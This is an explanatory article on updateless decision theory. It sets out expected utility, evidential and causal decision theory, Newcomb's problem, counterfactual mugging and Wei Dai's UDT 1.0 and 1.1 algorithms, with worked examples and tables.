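# Updateless decision theory, counterfactual worlds and free will

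## Background: how decision theories compare the actions one could take

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai set out in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum. An agent that follows it asks which general rule of behaviour looked best before any evidence came in, then does what that rule prescribes for its situation. Most decision theorists instead have the agent learn what it can, drop the possibilities that the evidence excludes, and pick the best action given what remains. The two methods agree in ordinary life but differ when another party responds to what the agent would do in a given situation, even if that situation never comes about. The standard examples are fanciful, with near-perfect predictors and boxes of money, but they bear on old questions about promises, threats and what it means to be able to act otherwise.

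### Expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, often without knowing for sure what will follow. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, uses the example of a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that passing is worth 100 to him, that studying costs him 10 in effort, and that he has a 90% chance of passing if he studies and a 40% chance if he does not. Then:

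- studying: 0.9 × (100 − 10) + 0.1 × (−10) = 80
- not studying: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

So he should study. Weirich's student talks himself out of it. Either he will pass or he will fail, he thinks, and in both cases the effort is wasted. His slip is to hold the chance of passing constant while he varies the action, although the action changes that chance. The general formula has to allow for this:

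EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a and s)

Here a is an action, s ranges over the possible states of the world, P is probability and U is utility. The leading theories differ on the meaning of "if".

### Prior, updating and policy

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it takes account of its observations. Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Say that a friend tosses a fair coin to pick one of two bags. Bag A holds three red balls and one white; bag B holds one red and three white. The agent draws a ball, looks at it, and wins a dollar for guessing the bag. The prior for bag A is 1/2. If the ball is red, Bayes' rule gives

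P(A given red) = (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

and the agent bets on A. This way of proceeding is updateful: the agent evaluates its choice by the updated probabilities.

The agent could instead have decided before the draw by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. There are four policies here, and by the prior the best is "bet on A if red, on B if white", which wins three times in four. Betting on the same bag regardless wins half the time, and the reverse rule wins one time in four. An agent following the best policy makes the same bet after seeing red as it would by updating. An agent that chooses its policy by the prior is updateless. It still counts the worlds where the ball is white, but they don't affect how it should bet after seeing red, because nothing in them depends on that bet.

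*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) explains how far this agreement extends. If a game consists only of chance events and the player's own moves, and the player forgets nothing, an updateful player can work backwards from the end without losing anything. This can fail if the game also includes events that depend on the player's strategy for some situation, whether or not the player has yet carried it out. AlephNeil imagines a robot that can read the player's mind. The bag game would include such an event if the friend could foresee the agent's bet on a red ball and changed the prize for white ones accordingly.

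### Two ways to read "if"

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that it has taken the action, treats this as a piece of news, and works out how likely each state is in the light of it:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a and s)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about. In a version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, building on a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker's, the weights are the probabilities of subjunctive conditionals:

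EU(a) = Σ P(if a were done, s would hold) × U(a and s)

If the action cannot affect the state s, as with past events, that weight is the unconditional probability of s. The two formulas agree in the student's case because studying both causes passing and is a sign of it.

Decision theories disagree on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor, whom later writers often call Omega, has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The predictor is reliable, and the agent knows all of this.

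| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility is measured in dollars. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. It would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate. A CDT agent reasons that the money is already in place. If the opaque box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

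The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, because given what was in the boxes, each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Gary Drescher discussed this reply in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. On the causal view, the problem resembles an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. Drescher pointed out that the examinee does not know the marking scheme, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem does and can choose accordingly. Weirich describes a middle position in which defenders of CDT can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but still hold that the later act of one-boxing is irrational.

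EDT also has a problem case. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a common genetic cause might explain the correlation between smoking and lung cancer. His suggestion did badly as science, but suppose it is true and smoking is otherwise harmless and pleasant. Brian Skyrms argued that it would then be foolish to abstain in order to make it less likely that one has the gene (1980, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*). But abstaining is evidence that one lacks the gene, so a simple EDT agent will abstain. Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough knowledge of its own motives would mostly avoid this mistake. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) reply with a blackmail case designed to defeat this defence.

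### Counterfactuals about actions and about observations

An agent that compares its options has to consider actions it will not take. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently than it does, such as "If I took the earlier train, I would be on time." Drescher's talk describes a creature in a simulated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The creature works out that it would fall if it went towards the cliff, so it never goes there. Its reasoning about the fall is useful and correct, even though it helps prevent the fall from happening.

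Soares and Fallenstein describe EDT and CDT as two methods for constructing action counterfactuals. An EDT agent conditions on the action, while a CDT agent takes a causal diagram, cuts the links leading into its own action, sets the action, and follows the consequences forward. They consider neither method good enough and think nobody has yet found one that is.

An observation counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or what the agent would do, if it had observed something else. For example, a shopkeeper leaves a new cashier alone in the shop because she believes that if he found a wallet on the counter, he would hand it in. Even if no wallet ever turns up, he has the job because of that belief. An updateful agent normally has no reason to weigh such claims about itself, because they concern worlds that its evidence has excluded. An updateless agent does consider them, and they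 can determine which action it chooses.

### Plans that one later refuses to carry out

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would have committed itself beforehand to a plan that it refuses to carry out when the time comes. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of a person who decides on Tuesday that if he buys whisky the next day, he should leave it until the weekend, however tempted he is. On Wednesday he buys it and drinks it at once. Changing one's mind after learning something unexpected does not count, because the plan must already have covered the situation that came about.

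Familiar examples of dynamic inconsistency involve preferences that shift with time. Chrisoula Andreou's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who wants to save for a decent retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence. But an agent can be dynamically inconsistent even if their preferences stay the same. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after Derek Parfit, a traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who can tell what she will do offers to take her to town, provided that she will pay on arrival. AlephNeil assigns a utility of 0 to being left in the desert and 10 to being rescued, and subtracts 1 for paying. Beforehand, she would want to bind herself to pay, because 9 is better than 0. But once in town, she would keep her money, because 10 is better than 9. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the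 desert.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) observes that CDT and EDT agents both fail here. The CDT agent's failure is unsurprising, but the EDT agent's is more informative, because the same agent did well in Newcomb's problem. There the opaque box was still closed when the agent chose, so its choice was evidence about the contents. In town, the agent has already seen that the driver rescued it, so its choice is no longer evidence about whether it was rescued. Updating on what it saw has removed its reason to pay, which suggests that updating itself may be the problem.

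One remedy is to bind oneself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or as savers do when they choose retirement schemes that penalize withdrawals. This works only for people who foresee the problem. Another remedy, defended by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, is resoluteness. On their view, a rational agent deliberates in the way that serves it best overall, so it carries out a plan that it did well to adopt, even when another action would now suit it better. The standard test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, really intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day's illness, but nobody has to drink it to keep the money. On Gauthier's and McClennen's view, one should form the plan and then drink the toxin. Andreou reports no wide agreement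 on this, and critics who find drinking it absurd count the verdict against the theory.

UDT is similar to resoluteness, but it goes further. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes an agent that behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, even those it never thought of in advance. The agent follows a policy because it looked best by the agent's prior, and needs no actual plan or promise. Anyone who thinks that a plan binds because the agent adopted it will find this hard to accept.

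### Where the theory came from

In *Good and Real*, published in May 2006, Drescher tries to reconcile choice, among other things, with a purely mechanical universe. He has described the book's approach to decisions as a modified form of evidentialism. In the 2009 talk, he argued that people can have a choice about things that their actions neither change nor cause, such as the million in Newcomb's opaque box.

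Yudkowsky was meanwhile developing timeless decision theory. His one-sentence version of it begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He illustrates the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator knows that the Venus calculator shows the same number, even though no signal has passed between them. The numbers match because both results depend on the same mathematical fact, and two runs of one decision procedure match for the same reason.

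In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which a predictor asks for money after a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid out a much larger sum, but only to someone who would hand over the money when asked. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the toss, too late to commit to paying. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* followed on 13 August. Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with some new ones to design a decision algorithm for an AI that does no explicit updating. The name "updateless" came later. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky posted a summary of the timeless theory and acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the problems it left open. Outside the forum, Gauthier had argued along similar lines in 1994 for making decisions by whole policies.

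### What a UDT agent commits itself to

In the form that Dai gave the theory in 2010, the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ P(w) × U(w under π)

where w runs over possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of each, and U(w under π) is the utility of the way that world goes if the agent follows π. The formula contains three commitments.

An updateless agent evaluates its options using its prior probabilities. A world that the evidence has ruled out still counts toward expected utility at its prior probability, so the agent may accept a certain loss in the world it observes in exchange for a gain in a world it knows it is not in.

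An agent following updateless decision theory chooses a policy, which assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. The agent doesn't evaluate actions separately. It performs an action because the best policy assigns that action to its present observation.

An updateless agent takes into account every place where its decision procedure, or something logically tied to it, affects a world. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other agent gets 0. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) assigns some probability p to its twin cooperating, values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and so defects. But the twins cannot act differently, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each or 1 each, and an agent that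 takes both runs of the procedure into account cooperates.

Smoking is different, on AlephNeil's account, because having the gene does not depend on the smoker's decision procedure in the way that a predictor's prediction does. The UDT agent therefore ignores the correlation and smokes. One reader objected that this reframes the problem to get the right answer. The objection has some force, because in the original story the gene influences the choice, and AlephNeil's version leaves that out. To sort the correlations properly, the agent would need to know what else would be different if its procedure had a different output. This requires a logical counterfactual, a supposition that a mathematically settled fact were otherwise. Dai's post leaves this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine".

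## Counterfactual mugging: paying in one world for a gain in another

Counterfactual mugging is one of the simplest problems in which an updateless agent gives money away knowing it will get nothing back. Omega, a predictor the agent knows to be honest, says it has just tossed a fair coin. Because the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent has never heard of this arrangement before and will never meet Omega again.

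In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov rules out some easy justifications for paying. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, when it can no longer win the prize, so it can't commit to paying in advance. Had it known beforehand, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it failed to pay, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically all branches of a quantum universe, so the agent can't console itself that a copy of it is collecting the prize in another branch.

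### Why agents that update refuse

The CDT agent reasons that it cannot change how the coin landed and that, on tails, paying only loses it $100. It therefore values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0.

The EDT agent also refuses to pay because, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, it has already seen the outcome. Paying would be good evidence that Omega would have rewarded it on heads, but the probability of heads is now zero whether it pays or not, so that evidence doesn't change what it expects to receive. LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem lists the same two verdicts and describes the answer of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory as undefined.

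Either agent would gladly have bound itself before the toss, when paying on tails was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

A CDT agent will commit to paying only if it hasn't seen the coin and Omega hasn't yet made its forecast. Once the forecast is made, a commitment can't change it, so CDT counts only the possible loss of $100 on tails. A reader of Dai's 2009 post made this point about a programmer who follows CDT and is writing an agent that might face the mugging. If Omega has already made its forecast, the programmer writes an agent that refuses. An EDT programmer who hasn't seen the coin would still write an agent that pays, since choosing to do so is evidence that Omega foresaw a paying agent.

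What exactly has to change for an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act? *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses causal diagrams that include the agent's decision rule alongside its decision, and finds that two changes are necessary. The agent must evaluate rules instead of single acts, and it must stop conditioning on what it has observed. The mugging shows why one change alone won't do. On a causal reading, with a perfect predictor whose forecast depends on the agent's rule, the values of paying compared with refusing are:

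| | Conditioning on tails | Keeping the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the act of paying | −$100 | −$50 |
| Evaluating the rule "pay on tails" | −$100 | +$4,950 |

An agent that evaluates rules but knows the coin landed tails gives the heads world no weight, so the rule of paying looks as bad as the act of paying. An agent that keeps its prior but evaluates only the act gives the loss half weight and sees no gain, because the act has no effect in the heads world.

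### Dai's 2009 algorithm

Dai's original procedure, now called UDT 1.0, makes both changes at once, without explicit instructions to make either. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input string, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output string, Y. It also has a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of which is a way the universe might be, with S running somewhere inside it. Its utility function assigns a value to each combination of ways the programs might run.

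When X arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes a possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It looks through the world programs for whatever would follow. A program that calls S with input X will receive Y. Dai calls effects of this sort computational consequences.
3. It also looks for logical consequences. A program may contain different code that always gives the same answer as S, or code that returns just the first bit of S's answer. To suppose that S returns Y is to suppose something about what that code returns as well.
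4. It can't work all this out with certainty, so it consults its "mathematical intuition", the subroutine whose workings Dai leaves open. This returns a probability for each combination of runs, E1 of program P1, E2 of program P2 and so on, given that the output is Y. Call these probabilities P_Y.
5. It computes the expected utility of Y, which is Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …).
6. It repeats this for every possible output and returns the one that scores highest.

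An agent's preferences about one world often don't depend on what happens in another. In that case, the utility function separates into a utility and a weight for each world, and the weights serve as prior probabilities. None of the six steps changes those weights. The input X matters only because it identifies which calls to S the algorithm's answer will affect.

The 2009 version picks an output only for the input it has received. Dai later changed it to choose a whole policy, to coordinate its outputs across different inputs. Only one input in the mugging calls for a decision, so both versions give the same answer.

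Dai acknowledged that his theory still lacked the mathematical intuition and a method for turning a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also called expected utility a placeholder wherever the uncertainty is mathematical.

### The mugging as a world program

Dai wrote the mugging as a few lines of Python. In his program Omega asks for money on heads and pays out on tails, the reverse of Nesov's version. With Nesov's labels, and in plainer notation, it runs like this:

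```
World(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin = tails and S("tails") = "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin = heads and Predict(S, "tails") = "pay":
        balance = balance + 10,000
```

The agent starts with $100. On tails the program runs S and subtracts $100 if the answer is "pay". On heads it never asks S for a decision. It runs the predictor, which works out what S would have answered on tails. With a perfect predictor and a utility equal to the final balance, the algorithm compares two rows:

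| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So S returns "pay". The difference between the averages is the $4,950 that Nesov calculated.

The answer S gives on tails appears in two places in this program, although the agent faces a decision in only one of them. A CDT or EDT agent that had seen tails would discard the heads run before calculating anything. Dai's algorithm keeps it, and because the predictor's output there depends on S, the heads run favours paying. This argument depends on Dai's assumption that, according to the mathematical intuition, the predictor would probably return "pay" if S did.

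He also assumes that each dollar is worth as much as the last. Paying leaves this agent with nothing on tails, and if having nothing meant starvation, the loss could outweigh the chance of a prize. An updateless agent may then refuse to pay, because being updateless determines which worlds it considers but not what it values in them.

### How good the odds have to be

Since the terms are so generous, the agent should pay even when heads was quite unlikely. Let q be the prior probability of heads, the rewarding side, and keep the predictor perfect. Paying has an average balance of q × $10,100, and refusing leaves $100 either way. Paying is better when

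q × 10,100 > 100, that is, when q > 1/101

or a little under 1%. An agent whose prior gave heads a 2% chance should still hand over the money.

Now make the coin fair again and let the predictor be right with probability a, whichever way the agent would choose. The averages are:

- paying: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000a) = 50 + 5,000a
- refusing: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000(1 − a)) = 5,100 − 5,000a

These are equal when a = 0.505, so Omega needs to be right only 50.5% of the time, which a shrewd acquaintance might manage. The EDT agent's threshold in Newcomb's problem was 50.05%, because the prize there was a thousand times the sum at stake, whereas here it is a hundred times. With a fair coin, Omega must be at least one percentage point more likely to predict payment from an agent that would pay than from one that would refuse.

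The prior can also include predictors that reward refusal. One reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. The expected value of a policy of paying Omega is (1 − p) × $4,950, and that of refusing is p × $10,000, so the agent should pay Omega only if p is below about 33%.

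One reader replied that No-mega no longer matters once Omega has turned up. Another answered that an updateless agent can't use Omega's arrival to dismiss No-mega, since No-mega's worlds keep their prior weight. Yudkowsky responded that it depends on what No-mega predicts. If No-mega predicts what he would do without having heard of No-mega, he would have no reason to refuse Omega, so he wouldn't collect from No-mega. An agent that pays Omega is therefore relying on a prior in which, allowing for the sums involved, predictors who reward payment carry more weight than predictors who punish it. Nesov's story encourages that assumption by mentioning only Omega.

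### When the algorithm agrees with Bayes

In the game with two bags, an agent that kept its prior made the same bet as one that updated. Dai's second example shows his algorithm matching Bayes' rule over a series of observations. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without putting any back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The agent tries to maximise its average score.

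The world programs are the 10! (3,628,800) possible orders of the ten balls, counting each ball as distinct, and all have equal weight. Suppose the first two draws were red. The input to S is the history "red, red", and the agent has to choose a number to return.

Only 806,400 of the orders begin with two red balls, and only in those does the program call S with this history. In 302,400 of them the third ball is red, and in 504,000 it is white. The part of the total score that depends on the agent's answer, r, is

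302,400 × log r + 504,000 × log(1 − r)

which is highest when r = 302,400 ÷ 806,400 = 3/8. A Bayesian who updated on the two draws would say the same, since three of the eight remaining balls are red. The other 2,822,400 orders are still in the sum at full weight, but they add the same amount whatever the agent says here, so they can't affect the choice.

In Dai's sample run, the first two balls were red, and the agent's first three probabilities for red were 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8. All five red balls were out after the seventh draw, so the agent gave red a probability of zero for the last three draws and lost nothing.

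The reason is general. The expected utility of any output splits into two sums:

Σ P(w) × U(w) over worlds where the agent receives X + Σ P(w) × U(w) over all other worlds

If the second sum is the same for every output, the first sum alone determines how the outputs rank. Dividing the first sum by the probability of X turns its weights into updated probabilities and doesn't change the ranking. The agent therefore chooses as it would after updating by Bayes' rule, without setting any world's probability to zero. In the mugging, the second sum depends on the output because it includes the heads world, where the agent's balance is $10,100 if it pays on tails and $100 if it refuses.

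### A card game with no Omega in it

Much of the resistance to paying may come from distrust of the story. One reader of Nesov's post proposed a version in which Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people after the coin toss rules out the reward, a priceless secret. Another replied that anyone who heard such a request should sooner conclude that they had gone mad. Even in the original version, where Omega asks for $100, a stranger telling this story would sound like a swindler.

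In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a one-round card game with the same structure but no swindler. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she drew. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating his true belief. Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks, but he sits in another room and can't see her face.

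Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says zero and she loses nothing, which is her best possible result. If she keeps it hidden, she loses something. So if she considers only the card in her hand, she will show it.

But Bob can foresee that she would show a Low card. If she had drawn a High one and kept it hidden, he would have taken her silence as proof that it was High. Her two policies compare as follows:

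| Alice's policy | Loss with Low | Loss with High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice never shows her card, Bob learns nothing from her silence and says ½, so she loses 25¢ each time. Before the draw, she would want to commit to this. Once she holds a Low card, staying silent means paying 25¢ so that she would have saved 75¢ if she had drawn a High card.

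Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to the mugging. It is much easier to imagine, because it only requires Bob to be able to guess how Alice plays, instead of a predictor with Omega's powers. Similar situations arise in ordinary life. A company that wants to keep a takeover secret has to decline to comment on takeover rumours even when there is no takeover, or else "no comment" will reveal the takeover when there is one. The company's choice is easier to justify than Alice's, though, because it will face the same journalists again and its silence protects its reputation, whereas an updateful Alice can't give this reason because she plays only once.

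### The objection from actual loss

An agent that pays Omega ends up with $100 less than if it had refused, and it knows this when it pays. Nesov himself wondered whether a benefit that is only counterfactual can count as winning. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem often defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer. Here the refuser can make the same argument, since among agents whose coin landed tails, those who refuse are better off than those who pay.

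Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) carefully states the view behind this objection. The paper is mainly about how to form beliefs about one's own place in the world, but its defence relies on the general point that an agent chooses among the actions open to it. Before the toss, an agent may be able to commit to paying, and if so it should. An agent "born into" the problem can only pay or refuse, and for it the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. On this view, it is consistent to commit when one can and to refuse when one never committed.

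The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar distinction in discussing Newcomb's problem. He argues that an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which carries out a plan without deciding anything, so the benefits of being bound don't show what an unbound agent should decide. The argument can be taken further in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that has seen tails would prefer not to be committed to paying. If it keeps its money, it learns that it wasn't committed.

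The usual reply is to judge the choice from before the coin toss. A reader of Nesov's post asked others to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said it would have paid them $10,000 if they had been the kind of person to give up $100. They would wish they had been, so they should want to be that kind of person, and so should pay when asked. Yudkowsky's circle found this persuasive, but another reader immediately pointed out that the argument treats heads and tails as still equally likely, even though Omega has just said that the coin came up tails.

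Another reader offered a more everyday case. A lottery company is selling its last two $100 tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? One answer was yes, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. That suggests people do sometimes honour a bet according to how it looked at the time. But unlike in counterfactual mugging, you will go on living next to this neighbour and may want other favours from him. He would also have given you the winnings even if he had thought you would refuse to repay him for a losing ticket. These differences could easily explain the sense of debt.

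Some defenders of paying prefer a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that always pay make $9,900 every time, while agents that never pay make nothing. But an agent doesn't need to care about its counterfactual selves to pay here. An updateful EDT agent can also pay, because its payment on heads is evidence that it would have paid on tails, and therefore that it will receive $10,000 in the actual world. The symmetrical version is therefore a clearer argument against CDT than against updating.

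The view from before the toss is stronger when applied to designing an agent. Someone building an agent that might be mugged, and who doesn't know how the coin will land, should build one that pays. In the discussion under his post, Dai tried turning this into a rule that the agent should do whatever its creator would have wanted, as if the creator had had unlimited time to write down the best response to every possible input. But as the exchange about Omega's earlier forecast showed, the creator's wishes depend on the creator's own decision theory.

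A related argument appeals to stability. An updateful agent that expects muggings has reason to rewrite itself as one that pays, while an agent that already pays for updateless reasons has no such reason to change. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time in this way, and sketch results for several versions of UDT. Stability is a good reason to build an updateless agent, but it doesn't obviously give an updateful agent that has already seen tails a reason to pay.

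Dai's own framework suggests another answer, that the agent cares about both worlds. Its utility function ranges over runs of all the world programs on its list, and it still cares about the other runs after finding out which one it is in. Dai recommended as the default a setting borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which every mathematical structure exists. In that setting the self who sees heads is real, so paying benefits someone who exists elsewhere. But the answer works only for agents with such preferences. Someone who cares only about the world she can see has not miscalculated if she refuses to pay. An agent could also care about the other world slightly less than its own. If Omega's prize were $101 instead of $10,000, a fully updateless agent would still pay, for an average gain of 50 cents, but an agent that discounted the other world by even 2% would not.

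### Keeping faith with one's past self

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied tries to defend paying without relying on other realities. He proposes that we stop treating the problem as a dispute about which choice is rational. Everyone agrees that commitments can be valuable, so a person may as well make one very general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Paying Omega is then a way of cooperating with one's past self, much like keeping a promise. Soares and Fallenstein point to a closely related procedure from academic philosophy, published by Christopher Meacham in 2010, in which an agent acts as it would have bound itself to act.

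Schmied's approach makes paying easier to understand, and it fits the way people feel about resolutions. It is less helpful in explaining why someone who never made the general commitment should pay. DiGiovanni's agent, born into the problem, has no promise to keep, and telling it to act as though it had made one just restates the conclusion it disputes. DiGiovanni accepts that you can't refute someone who holds, as a basic principle, that decisions should be the best ones according to the prior. The two sides disagree about that principle, and the calculation of $4,950 can't settle the dispute because both accept it.

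It is also unclear which past self deserves the cooperation. The agent learned the rules of the game and the result of the toss at the same moment, so it never knew the rules while still unsure of the result. The self who would have committed has to be a reconstruction. Demski and Garrabrant raise the broader worry that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas a real agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

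Abram Demski has suggested a distinction that helps to explain why people who take one box in Newcomb's problem may still refuse to pay Omega. In what he calls all-upside updatelessness, the agent expects to gain from updateless reasoning in the very situation it finds itself in. In mixed-upside cases, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real, and whether there is a gain at all depends on the agent's prior. LessWrong's later reference entry on counterfactual mugging classifies it as mixed-upside, unlike Newcomb's problem.

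Demski notes that a decision theory can be designed to handle the all-upside cases without handling muggings. He thinks a natural theory is unlikely to do the reverse, and sees a case for two separate mechanisms. One would secure the all-upside gains, where strong guarantees seem possible. The other would handle muggings with weaker guarantees, because there the agent has to weigh a loss it can see against a gain supported only by its prior.

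## A coordination game with oneself: why the theory chooses whole policies

Dai's original algorithm, UDT 1.0, handles counterfactual mugging, but it can fail when the agent must choose a response to each of two inputs and the payoff depends on the combination. It can fail even if the agent's two possible selves want the same thing.

### Ten dollars or twenty

abramdemski and JoshuaFox give a simple case. Someone tosses a fair coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate the agent to find out what it would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

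The agent should obviously take $20 however the coin lands. But suppose it sees heads and runs UDT 1.0. It supposes that its procedure, S, returns "$20" on the input "heads", and looks for what follows. What S returns on "tails" is a separate mathematical fact, so the agent needs a probability for it. Let p be the probability that S returns "$10" on "tails", and suppose for now that p stays the same whichever answer the agent considers for "heads". The two options are then worth:

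- choosing $10: 10p
- choosing $20: 20(1 − p)

The coin's prior doesn't change these figures, because the same pair of answers is compared in both the heads world and the tails world. Choosing $10 is better when 10p > 20 − 20p, or p > 2/3. An agent that puts p at 0.8 expects $8 from choosing $10 and $4 from choosing $20, so it chooses $10.

If the self that sees tails expects the same of the self that sees heads, it takes $10 too. Each has then predicted the other correctly, and either would get nothing by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024) describes UDT 1.0 as one player in a large game with its own selves in other situations. The players all share a utility function, but they can still settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another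 outcome they could reach.

The agent would do better if it thought its two answers were linked, so that choosing $20 on heads made $20 on tails very likely. UDT 1.0 allows such a link but has no step that guarantees one.

Dai found the flaw himself. He had often described his theory as finding the best overall function from inputs to outputs, but the algorithm he wrote down looked only for the best output for the input it had received. He had assumed the two searches would give the same result, because the algorithm accounts for logical links between its own runs. In 2010 he posted an apparent counterexample. Two identical copies of an agent receive different numbers, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B without communicating. The result is worth 20 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

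### Dai's repair

Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, ignores its input at first. It considers every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement, works out what would follow from each, and picks the best. It then looks up the output that this mapping assigns to the input it received.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), writes the two versions side by side. E is a combination of runs of the world programs, and M is the mathematical intuition. On receiving input X, UDT 1.0 returns the output Y with the highest value of

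EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. UDT 1.1 finds the mapping f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

and returns f(X). Here M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements the whole mapping f. The input doesn't appear in the second sum, so the agent can do the calculation once, before it has observed anything, and just consult the result from then on.

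In the game with the coin, there are four mappings to compare:

| On heads | On tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |

The last one wins. The agent no longer needs to guess p, since each mapping specifies both answers.

Dai's game with two copies has two best mappings, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". If one copy followed the first and the other followed the second, they could give the same answer. They avoid this by sharing a tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever mapping comes first in alphabetical order. Both copies run the same code on the same list, so they pick the same mapping, and their different numbers then lead them to different answers. The same rule wouldn't help if they applied it to single answers. If each UDT 1.0 copy thought the other equally likely to say A or B, both would find their two options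 tied, choose A and get nothing.

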